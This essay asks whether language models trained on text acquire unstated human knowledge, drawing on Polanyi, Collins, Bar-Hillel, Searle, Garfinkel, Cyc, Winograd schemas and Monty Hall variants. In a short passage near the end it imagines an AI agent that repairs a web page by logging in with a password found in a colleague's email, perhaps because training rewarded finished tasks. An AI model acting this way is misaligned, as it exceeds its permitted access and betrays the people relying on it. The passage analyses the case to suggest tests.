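# Do AI systems trained on language acquire the tacit knowledge it carries?

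## The argument and the kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses without stating it, and often without being able to state it. Ordinary conversation depends on it. Someone filling a kettle calls out, "Is there any milk?" and a voice from the next room answers, "Sam's just had cereal." Taken literally, the reply is only about what Sam ate. To understand it as "probably not", a listener has to know that people pour milk on cereal, that a household keeps only a carton or two at a time, and that Sam lives in this one. The listener must also know that the question was about a usable amount of milk in this house, not a few drops at the bottom of a carton, and that people usually mean a seemingly unrelated reply as an answer. The speakers stated none of this and would find it hard to list beforehand.

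Philosophers and sociologists have studied tacit knowledge since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in craftsmen, scientists and the people who learn from them. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, raise the new question of whether a program can acquire such knowledge from language. These programs learn from an enormous quantity of writing, and people interact with them largely in words. One argument holds that the use of language carries its users' unstated knowledge, so a program that learns and interacts in this way acquires that knowledge too. If the argument is sound, it explains how a program that has never been in a kitchen can take the remark about cereal as an answer.

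### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Developers first assemble a corpus, the body of text on which they will train it. The training program feeds the model a stretch of this text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The program then looks up the word that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word, and training tries to make the sum of these penalties over the corpus as small as possible:

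L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Suppose a sentence about electronics continues with the word "short". A model that gave "short" a probability of 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 1.6, while one that gave it 0.8 incurs a penalty of about 0.2. After each batch of text, the program shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody programs in facts such as what milk is for. Knowledge of any kind, from spelling to physics, can lower the penalty if it improves the prediction, and the program does not distinguish between kinds.

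Developers usually add a second stage, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. They also set the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and strengthen whatever led to correct results. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, AlphaProof, a mathematics system that learned from some eighty million formal statements while a program called Lean checked its proofs. Current systems also learn from images.

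All of this makes the evidence harder to interpret. A rater who prefers one apology to another passes on a social judgement that she might be unable to state as a rule, and that perhaps no writer in the corpus has made. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist of science Collins and the computer scientist Thorne allow that human trainers could put pieces of spoken know-how into a model "by hand". Photographs of kitchens show things that nobody thought to describe. So when a current system displays some piece of unstated knowledge, that does not establish that the knowledge came from text. A failure is slightly more informative, because if a system lacks something after training on text, pictures and correction together, then text did not supply it to that system, unless later tuning hid what the text had supplied. Testing a claim about text properly requires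 a model trained without images, sound or action, and preferably not yet tuned by human raters. The systems that most people use meet neither condition.

### Language, text and corpus

"Trained on language" is also a loose description. Language is a practice that includes speech, with its tone, interruptions and corrections, and much of it happens while the speakers are looking at the same thing. Text is only the written part of language, and a training corpus is a nonrandom sample of text, since developers use what they can obtain.

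A claim about language may not hold for text, and a claim about text may not hold for the corpus a given model was trained on, so an argument that moves from language to a model has to justify both steps. The cereal exchange is language that probably never became text, though novelists have written thousands of exchanges like it. A physicist's email to a close colleague is text but is unlikely to enter a corpus, and Collins and Thorne class such messages with conversation once the two people have met face to face. In their account, the models have the formal written literature of physics and some of the informal writing, while new physics takes shape in talk within small closed groups.

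### Polanyi on knowing and telling

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, starts his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", which is the best-known phrase in the subject. His first example is that people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already offered an explanation based on two ways of being aware of something. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his bat, his grip and many small muscular movements. He is aware of these only through the stroke they produce, and if he looks at the bat instead, he loses the stroke. Polanyi called his awareness of the ball focal and his awareness of the bat subsidiary, and held that people are uncertain or ignorant of whatever they know only by relying on it. Words work the same way, and "table"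 loses its meaning for anyone who repeats it twenty times while attending to lips and tongue. Polanyi concluded that a statement conveys nothing until somebody understands it, and that understanding is itself tacit. His conclusion therefore covers much more than skills such as cycling and swimming, because it implies that even a textbook depends on knowledge it does not contain.

He granted that teachers do teach skills, but answered that their instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort. A pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell him. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, which a witness could use to put together a likeness of a suspect. The file helped the witness convey a face, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

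The philosopher Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the meaning of "cannot tell" is less clear than the slogan suggests. It may mean that nobody can put all of the knowledge into words at one time, or that some of it can never be put into words. Polanyi's examples fit both readings. Harry Collins, the sociologist who later wrote with Thorne, dealt with the ambiguity by dividing tacit knowledge into kinds.

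### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Collins came to tacit knowledge by studying the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which sends short electrical pulses across carbon dioxide gas at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory ran the first one in 1968 and announced it two years later, when the work was no longer secret. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from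 one. Even then, their first attempts often failed, and they made more visits and calls.

One of the obstacles was the position of a capacitor about the size of a car battery. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand this heavy object on the bench and run a wire up to the top electrode. That laser did not work. Builders who had picked up the ways of a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and theirs might. The explanation lies in inductance, the tendency of a conductor to resist rapid changes in current. A long wire has more of it than a short one, and the laser needed a very fast pulse. But people copied the mounting before they had the explanation. Collins and Thorne describe two traditions of building, one of which happened to work, and the account in terms of inductance reached general circulation only afterwards.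 (They think it likely that whoever first turned the capacitor over did have inductance in mind.)

Relational tacit knowledge is Collins's term for knowledge that people could state but happen not to have stated. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes it as "tacit for no deep reason". Sometimes the reason is secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Sometimes the person who knows does not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. This happened with the laser's electrodes. Their designers passed on a set of equations and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact, and one laboratory found the machining impossible. Another laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of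 these lasers worked perfectly well.

One weakness of the laser case is that the copied short wire may not have been knowledge at all. Thornton doubts that it was, because nobody was responding to the wire's length. The builders got the length right by copying, and they might have copied a defect in the same way. Collins could reply that knowing something means being able to do it, and the builders could make a working laser. The same disagreement arises whenever a language model reproduces a pattern that happens to embody a fact.

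The other difficulty is that the study does not separate what the builders learned through talk from what they learned by looking, and an argument about language depends on that distinction. Collins and Thorne credit immersion in the discourse of a successful group. But the builders of 1971 also visited each other's laboratories, where they could see a capacitor hanging above an electrode without anybody mentioning it. The study does give good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the literature.

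### Bodies and customs

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in a trained body. The standard example is riding a bicycle, and here Polanyi supplied the rule that cyclists obey without knowing it. A rider who tilts by an angle α while moving at speed v must steer into a curve, on the side of the tilt, whose radius r satisfies

r ∼ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose radius quadruples when the speed doubles and halves when the tilt doubles. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it would not help, because no human can measure the angle, calculate the curve and turn the handlebars before falling off. Science can describe the task, and a robot with faster reactions might be able to perform it this way. Collins concludes that somatic knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains are made.

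Thornton objects that this confuses the task with the knowledge of it. Whether a robot can follow the formula is a fact about robots, and it is hard to see how that could make a cyclist's grasp of cycling less tacit. The objection is good, but it doesn't affect Collins's practical point that writing the rule down and being able to ride are different achievements.

The third kind of tacit knowledge comes from social customs. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a soldier can make with the same movement each time, with a greeting, which has to change with the company and the occasion. A movement that was friendly yesterday may come across today as a joke, as hostile, or as a sign that the person is foreign or mad. People learn these customs through socialisation, that is, by living in a group and having others correct them, rather than from a table of occasions. Collins calls this collective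 tacit knowledge because the group holds it and its members draw on it. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins compares the people in a society to the neurones in a single brain.

Collective knowledge is hard to state because rules for applying a rule need rules of their own. Collins made this point in 1974 with the x of school algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same thing in chalk or ballpoint, and on a Monday or a Tuesday, but that a capital X may mean something else, and that x can stand for different numbers in two equations while its use stays the same. The list could be extended indefinitely, and even a catalogue of every past use of x would not settle the next one. In a later book, Collins asked how people know when "2, 4, 6, 8" is followed by "10, 12, 14, 16" and when it is followed by "who do we appreciate?"

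Most real skills combine all three kinds, which is one reason earlier writers, including Collins himself, did not separate them. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work of making bread, but the people who eat it decide how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be good.

### Unsayable, or too much to write down

Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and that collective knowledge will stay tacit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that a genius may prove him wrong tomorrow. Others see tacit knowledge differently. Chuma and colleagues, who are developing their own computer memory and have a stake in redefining the problem, compare five positions. Polanyi held that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit understanding, with no sharp border between the two. The historian of science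 Thomas Kuhn thought that worked examples teach scientists things that rules cannot. The management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi believed that organisations can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors and models, although Nonaka later exempted knowledge held in the body. Haridimos Tsoukas, writing against them, denied that anyone can convert tacit knowledge and held that skilled people can only display it in dialogue.

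Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the boldest recent case that tacit knowledge is impossible in principle to put into words or rules. Cheng uses the old Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox flawlessly. The right angle of the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Cheng argues that these all vary continuously and depend on one another, whereas words and rules are discrete. Cheng's historical evidence is the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if–then rules for computers to apply, but the method succeeded only in narrow fields.

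The evidence does not support that conclusion. Polanyi's bicycle formula describes in finite writing quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another, as many formulas in physics do. A language model, Cheng's own example of what rules cannot capture, is also written down. It is a finite list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy, though nobody can read them as advice. The failure of expert systems shows that specialists could not dictate their knowledge as rules in any reasonable time. This is at least as consistent with there being too much knowledge to write down, and in the wrong form for people, as with the knowledge being impossible to put into words. Collins's case about collective knowledge is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on quantity. A record of every greeting up to today would still not settle how to greet someone tomorrow.

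The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect, because a model can learn from tacit knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. The knowledge only has to show in what people write, as knowledge about milk shows in a remark about cereal. Tsoukas argues against conversion, but his position allows for this, since people may also display in writing what they display in talk. Language models can't learn tacit knowledge that has no effect on what anyone says or writes.

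### Four premises and two stronger claims

The argument can now take a definite form.

1. Conversation draws on knowledge that the speakers do not state.
2. The way people use language carries that knowledge.
3. A model trained to predict text can recover it.
4. What the model recovers is knowledge.

If all four hold, a model with a large enough corpus acquires at least some of the tacit knowledge of the people who wrote it, and can use that knowledge through a language-mediated interface, where people and the system exchange only words. This restriction helps the argument because the model doesn't have to perform physical skills, such as riding a bicycle.

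Few people dispute the first premise, which the exchange about milk illustrates. The second holds to different degrees for the three kinds of knowledge. Relational knowledge enters language as soon as somebody mentions it. Language carries only part of a bodily skill such as cycling. A listener can learn a good deal about what cycling is like from cyclists' talk of wobbling, leaning and grazed knees, but still be unable to ride. The premise seems strongest for collective knowledge, the knowledge of customs, which Collins ranks as the hardest to state. Using words is itself a custom, so every well-judged sentence displays collective knowledge. Collins (2012) largely accepts the premise in *Language as a repository of tacit knowledge*. He argues that a community's practices form its language, and that a person can acquire the language, and the practical understanding that goes with it, without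 engaging in all the practices. Otherwise the division of labour would break down, because people constantly have to understand work that they do not do. He calls this fluency interactional expertise. But he is writing about people who learn among other people, and he and Thorne deny that training a model on a written corpus is equivalent.

The third premise extends the argument from language to text and then to the corpus. Training supports this premise by penalising bad guesses. If the next line of a story is "I'll get some on my way home", a model that has in some form registered that cereal uses up milk will give that line a higher probability than one that has not. But a model might predict the line just as well from simpler clues, such as how often "cereal", "milk" and "get some" appear near one another. Collins and Thorne raise a related doubt about the chat systems of 2023 to 2025,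 none of which were untuned text-only models. They suggest that where such systems seem to have grown cleverer, people may merely have written down more of the answers or put in corrections by hand.

Someone could accept all of that and still reject the fourth premise. Collins says that being able to ride a bicycle means knowing how to ride it, whether or not the rider can explain how, but he does not extend this reasoning to animals and machines. They can do things, he says, but they do not share our social and intentional life, so nobody should speak of them as having knowledge. Chuma and colleagues report an opposing view from the philosopher Céline Budding, who argues that a language model can have tacit knowledge if its internal states have the right structure and play the right causal role. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other while giving the same answers about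 milk.

Two stronger claims often accompany the argument. The first is that the knowledge a model recovers from text is enough for expert practice, so a system trained on what surgeons or laser builders write can do what they do, or at least guide someone through it. The second is that text records all human understanding, so a model trained on enough text would have all of it. Neither claim follows from the four premises. A model might recover much tacit knowledge from text and still lack what expert practice requires, and some human understanding might not be recorded in text even if much of it is.

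The TEA laser is evidence against the claim about completeness, at least for one device at one time. In 1971 several laboratories were using the working knowledge, but nobody could learn it from the literature. A journal later printed a more detailed article, with scale drawings, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and the manufacturers' part numbers. When members of an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, they first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins and Thorne expect this to go on indefinitely, because by the time each piece of relational knowledge reaches print, people at the front of the field are already relying on new pieces that nobody has written down. The written record would then always lag behind working knowledge, even if every piece were eventually published.

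## Common sense and what conversation takes for granted

The first premise of the argument covers common sense, which almost everyone has, as well as specialist knowledge of the kind the TEA laser builders lacked. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things and people that speakers leave out because they assume everyone has it. Some of the earliest evidence came from attempts at machine translation, which had trouble with sentences that a child can follow.

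### A toy box in a pen

In the 1950s many researchers hoped that computers would soon translate documents without human help. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued against them with a four-sentence story in which Little John is looking for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." In English, "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose between two words. Every competent reader picks the enclosure, and few notice the ambiguity.

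The grammar allows both meanings, a dictionary lists both, and none of the other sentences mentions a playpen. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big the three objects are, and a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel used a second example to show that neighbouring words can't replace this knowledge. A program that chooses the writing instrument whenever the word "inkstand" appears nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

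Bar-Hillel was arguing against the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel thought this was true only of the intelligent readers people write for. The story doesn't mention the size of a playpen, so reading more of it wouldn't help a program.

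When Bar-Hillel raised this with colleagues, they usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that they were asking for a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

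The example is good evidence for the first premise, and anyone can invent more like it. But Bar-Hillel also claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the choice, and the example doesn't support a conclusion nearly that strong. He showed that the deciding fact was missing from the story and from the dictionaries of his day. He did not consider a program trained on millions of other stories, some about children, boxes and playpens.

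### A hamburger delivered to the letter

Bar-Hillel's example depends on a word with two meanings. The philosopher John Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argued that hearers need unstated assumptions even when every word is clear. In his example, a customer orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard. The kitchen cooks exactly that, but serves it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that only a jackhammer could break open. Or it makes a hamburger a mile wide and delivers it by knocking down the restaurant wall. In both cases the kitchen has followed the words of the order, but the customer has not got what he asked for.

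The hamburger order is completely literal, unlike the reply about Sam's cereal, which means something other than its words. The order still depends on assumptions about food, restaurants and eating. The customer could try to repair it by adding "and not in plastic", but that wouldn't rule out a hamburger in ice, in a locked safe or delivered next year, and each addition relies on further assumptions about its own words. Collins met the same difficulty when he tried to list what a pupil must know about the x of school algebra.

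Searle concluded that a sentence has a literal meaning only against a background of such assumptions. Other philosophers reply that a sentence has a meaning independent of context, and that the assumptions are part of how people use it. The first premise holds on either view, because the waiter still needs the assumptions to bring the right thing.

The example raises a doubt about calling all of this knowledge. Probably no waiter has ever believed that hamburgers should not arrive in plastic, because he has never considered serving one that way. The first premise is false if it requires a separate belief for every mishap that speakers rule out, since there are endlessly many. It is more plausible if it means that people understand in general what meals are for and could work out an answer from that if asked.

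### What do you mean, you had a flat tyre?

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel examined what people leave unstated in conversation. He asked students to write what people had said on the left of a sheet and what they had understood on the right. One student recorded telling his wife that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter "without being picked up". On the right, he explained that Dana was their four-year-old son, that he had been bringing Dana home from nursery school, and that until then somebody had always had to lift Dana up to the meter. His wife replied by asking whether he had taken Dana to the record store. She knew he had stopped there, and she inferred from the penny that he had also parked somewhere with Dana, so she was asking whether Dana had been with him at the store.

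Garfinkel then told students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insist that the other person explain commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters. One woman told a student in her car pool about a flat tyre, and the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned for a moment, then became hostile, saying that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that the question was crazy. A man who asked "How are you?" went red in the face when the student asked whether he meant health, money or peace of mind. One student's fiancée put up with the questions for a minute and a half, then hid behind a magazine.

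These reactions suggest that people expect to be allowed to leave things out, and that they treat a demand for the missing part as an offence. Conversation therefore requires knowing which questions not to ask. This is a good example of collective tacit knowledge, since none of the people who got angry had ever needed to state the rule.

In another case, a husband watching television said that he was tired, and his wife asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored. He answered that he didn't know, and guessed that it was mainly physical. He seems not to have had a more exact meaning in mind. Garfinkel considered such vagueness normal in conversation, where people often wait for later remarks to clarify earlier ones. He denied that people understand one another by looking up agreed meanings, like entries on a computer's memory drum. If he was right, speakers do not already know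 some of what they leave unsaid, and they either work it out together as they talk or never do.

The experiments have obvious weaknesses. The students wrote the reports themselves, and Garfinkel had no comparison group in which they annoyed their friends in some other way. "What do you mean?" is also a common way to start a quarrel, so some of the anger may have come from friends who thought they were being accused of something. But that does not explain why the woman insisted there was nothing further to say about a flat tyre.

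### Writing common sense down by hand

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to build something close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. The project, Cyc, employed people to write common sense as statements in formal logic, from which a program could draw conclusions. Lenat (1995) gives three examples in *CYC*: a person has to be awake to eat; people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

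Lenat thought such statements "unlikely to be published", even in an encyclopedia for children, because writers can safely assume that readers know them. Saying them to another adult would be confusing or insulting, which is roughly what Garfinkel's students had found. Lenat described the work as automating the white space in documents.

Lenat had a second reason for not letting the program learn from text. A reader must already know something about boxes and pens to understand a sentence about them, so a program with no common sense could not begin to acquire it by reading. He planned to write roughly a million statements by hand and let the system read for itself from the mid-1990s.

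The engineers had answers to some of the older objections. They relied on inference to avoid having to list facts endlessly. Cyc knew about a thousand occupations, and one general rule, that people in one profession are mostly not in another, replaced up to a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". The engineers also recognised that common sense holds only by default. People usually can't see someone else's heart, for example, but a surgeon can during a heart operation. They therefore attached each statement to one or more contexts, and the program weighed arguments for and against a conclusion instead of treating every statement as strictly true. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledge that this flexibility has a drawback, because a program reasons far too slowly with a logic that can express anything people say in English.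 They credit Cyc with special methods for getting round this.

By 1995 the project had taken 100 person-years of work and reached its million statements. Cyc later found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one in finance, where Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Even here, the company's staff prepared the system by interviewing specialists and reading documents.

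Lenat had hoped that Cyc would become generally intelligent. Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, finds no evidence that it ever did, and puts the total at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over forty years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is more sympathetic. He calls Cyc awesome in scope and unwieldy in practice, and thinks its biggest problem for researchers was that it was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily find out why it worked when it did.

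Cyc's history supports Lenat's claim about how much people leave unsaid, since its developers kept adding rules for decades. It also suggests that writing rules by hand is a poor way to collect this knowledge. But it does not show that the knowledge is absent from text, because text can imply what people leave unsaid, which Lenat's reasoning overlooks. Perhaps no author has ever written that a person must be awake to eat, but many have written about people who slept through lunch and woke up hungry. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how often something is true and how often people write about it. This bias makes such facts harder to learn from text, but not necessarily impossible.

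### One changed word

Lenat explained the need for Cyc with a pair of sentences, adapted from an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had used in the 1970s:

- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

In the first sentence "they" means the police, and in the second it means the demonstrators. The word "because" introduces a reason for the arrest. Police arrest people to prevent violence, so a fear of violence explains the arrest if it was the police who were afraid. People get arrested for calling for violence, so that explains the arrest if it was the demonstrators who called for it. The sentences differ only in whether "they" feared violence or called for it. A program that always picks the nearer noun, or always the subject, therefore gets one right and one wrong, and it scores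 50% over many such pairs, the same as guessing.

Such a pair is called a Winograd schema. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a collection of them as a test of machine common sense. The pairs have to be chosen carefully, because a program could answer by association alone if "advocated" appears in writing much more often near "demonstrators" than near "police". Lenat had maintained that statistics about which words occur together would never resolve such questions.

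By 2019, language models given extra training on Winograd schemas were scoring over 90% on the test. In 2023 Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others published a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. These scores did not establish whether the models had common sense, because extra training on one type of question can teach a model how such questions are usually built.

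*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) dealt with that problem by testing models that had no such training. The largest was Gopher, a text-only model with 280 billion parameters, which DeepMind had trained to predict web pages, news, books and computer code. It had not yet been tuned using human ratings, and its developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. The study is therefore still useful, even though its models are now several generations old.

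The researchers gave a model a question x and scored each possible answer y, which consists of n tokens, by the average log-probability that the model assigned to them:

s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counted as the model's choice. They then repeated the test with x left out, so the model had to choose an answer without seeing the question. If a question requires common sense, the model should do no better than guessing on this second test. Where it does better, something about the wording gives the correct answer away. One item describes Tracy, who took another teacher's students on a trip and paid for everyone. The options for describing her are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". A model may prefer "very generous" without having read about the trip.

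The results for Gopher, in per cent correct, were as follows.

| Test | What the model has to choose | Guessing | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | The noun that fits, as in a Winograd schema | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | What people feel or do, and why | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| PIQA | Which of two methods works for a household task | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 |

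Gopher's best score, on household tasks, is the least informative because it got 73.2% without being given the task, and including the task added only about seven points. On WinoGrande, it did no better than chance without the question and scored twenty points higher with it. The smallest model in the study, with 44 million parameters, scored only 51.3% even with the question. Larger models scored steadily higher, although all of them were trained on the same collection of text. Gopher had therefore learned something from predicting text alone that it could use to choose between the nouns.

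The control catches answers that look right by themselves, but a model could still match answers to questions by association, without understanding the scene. Hoffmann and colleagues found that changes unrelated to common sense, such as the format of the prompt, could shift results by up to 19%. They also projected that models would need at least 100 trillion parameters to reach human level on three of the four tests. That projection assumed that developers would only make the same kind of model bigger. Developers instead added human feedback, practice tasks and other methods, so the projection is a poor guide to later systems.

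### Goats after the apocalypse

Once models did well on the standard tests, critics began to look for failures, usually ChatGPT's, on familiar puzzles with one detail changed. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. In the same year Colin Fraser gave it an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three. In Fraser's version the doors were glass, so the contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching.

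Later versions answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne think this was because people had supplied the answer, either online or by hand. To test this, they needed a variation that nobody had written about, so in the last week of April 2025 they gave twenty chat systems a puzzle about survivors of an apocalypse who agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant has chosen box A, the host has opened box C to show a goat, and the systems had to say whether the contestant should switch boxes.

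All twenty advised switching to box B for a better chance of the car. Some mentioned the apocalypse but said it made no difference. Collins and Thorne then put the question to people and kept ten replies, all of which considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A goat gives milk and meat, while a car needs petrol that nobody is delivering. Box A has only a one in three chance of containing the car, so it contains a goat two times in three, and a contestant who wants a goat does better to stay with it than to switch to B. One person improved on this by asking for box C, where the goat was already visible.

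The study's design makes this striking contrast hard to interpret. Collins and Thorne received fourteen human replies and discarded four. One was the single word "yes", one said not to change but gave no reason, and two got caught up in disputing the solution to the original puzzle. Even if none of those four people had thought of the goat, the result would be ten out of fourteen people against none out of twenty systems, which is still a large difference. But the twenty systems are not fully independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four of Google's Gemini.

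Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human respondents before giving them the new version, while the chat systems got the question without this introduction. Someone who has just heard the answer to a puzzle and then hears the same puzzle with an apocalypse added will naturally suppose that the apocalypse is there for a reason. That inference draws on unstated knowledge about conversation, much like the one that turns a remark about cereal into an answer. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the same introduction.

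The question also has no single right answer, because it leaves out what the contestant wants, and "the Monty Hall game" normally means one where people try to win a car. By my count of the published human replies, six recommended staying, one chose box C, and three made their advice depend on which prize the contestant wanted.

Two of the six who recommended staying had the odds wrong. The first respondent in the published list began by advising anyone hoping for the car to change to box B, as the chat systems did, and only then wondered whether a car would be worth more than a goat. The systems' advice was therefore defensible, but all of them failed to raise the question of what the contestant wanted.

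They probably had the relevant facts. Claude's reply mentioned "a post-apocalyptic world with limited resources" but said that the mathematics stayed the same. It had connected an apocalypse with scarcity but had not applied the scarcity to the prizes. Collins and Thorne suggest a possible reason, which they discuss as overshadowing: so much has been written about a standard problem that a model gives the usual answer and overlooks the details of the question. They cite two examples from Nikhil Anand. Asked for the chance that a cat that was already dead would be alive after a day in a box with a nuclear isotope, GPT-4o answered 50%. Asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds both, it had the farmer row back and forth as if there were still a wolf and a cabbage to consider. A model can fail in this way even when it has all the knowledge it needs, so these puzzles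 test whether it applies its knowledge more than whether it has it.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the goats differently within a year or two, after people had discussed the puzzle, or sooner if developers intervened. Their explanation does not easily account for another variation that Collins tried. He made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Few people had probably written about that version, and Collins and Thorne admit that the success still puzzles them. A correct answer about the apocalypse from a 2026 model would not settle the matter either, because their paper, which includes the goat solution, is now available to read and train on. A better test would give models a new puzzle of the same kind before anybody had published the answer. For example, a shipwrecked contestant could be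 choosing between one chest of gold and two of drinking water.

The twenty systems were commercial products that had received further training, and some had also been trained on images. Their failure shows only that this additional training did not guarantee that a system would detect an unstated condition.

### Noticing a condition and keeping to it

All the tests so far ask a system for an answer, but Searle's kitchen fails in a different way because it has to do something. A cook might be able to explain why nobody wants a hamburger in a block of plastic and still send one out. This difference matters more as companies build systems that carry out tasks on computers, because people give them short instructions and rely on them to respect unstated limits. Someone who asks a system to repair a broken web page does not normally tell it to leave her colleagues' email alone.

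Suppose the system repairs the page, but gets a file it needs by logging in with a password it found in one of those emails. Nobody had forbidden this. Her company could add a rule against it, but no list of permissions can cover everything, for the same reason that no hamburger order can.

A system might overstep a limit because it fails to work out where the limit lies. It might also work this out and carry on anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks and only the results were checked. Testers could try to separate the two by asking the system whether a particular action is allowed and then, in another session, giving it a task that the forbidden action would make easier. If it answers correctly but still oversteps, the problem is in what governs its actions, and more common sense would not fix it. Only a failure to work out the limit would count against the claim that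 models acquire the knowledge people leave unsaid.

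## Language as a store of practical understanding

Speakers leave a great deal unsaid. A newcomer could pick up this missing knowledge by learning to talk as they do only if the second premise also holds, that the way people use language carries what they know. Collins made the fullest case for this premise in his 2012 essay on language as a repository of tacit knowledge, years before language models could hold a conversation. He was defending his claim that people can come to understand a practice by talking, without taking part in it.

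### Talking lions

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins agrees that most of us would not, because the lions' language, which he calls Lionese, would have grown up around pulling down zebras and tearing them apart, and people do not live like that. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading early critic of artificial intelligence, thought the same reasoning ruled out talking computers, because something without a body could not learn a language that depends on what its speakers do with their bodies. He called an early paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent".

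Collins thinks this confuses the group with its members. Lionese would not exist if lions in general did not hunt, but not every speaker of Lionese has to hunt. A lion too lame to catch anything would still grow up among hunters and learn to talk as they do. According to his social embodiment thesis, a community's language depends on the bodies its members typically have and what they do with them. According to his minimal embodiment thesis, an individual can become fluent with only as much of a body as conversation requires. Dreyfus had argued that lions could not share the concept of a chair because their legs do not bend the right way for sitting. Collins replied that a lion cub with the capacity for speech would learn to recognise chairs if it grew up among people who sat on them.

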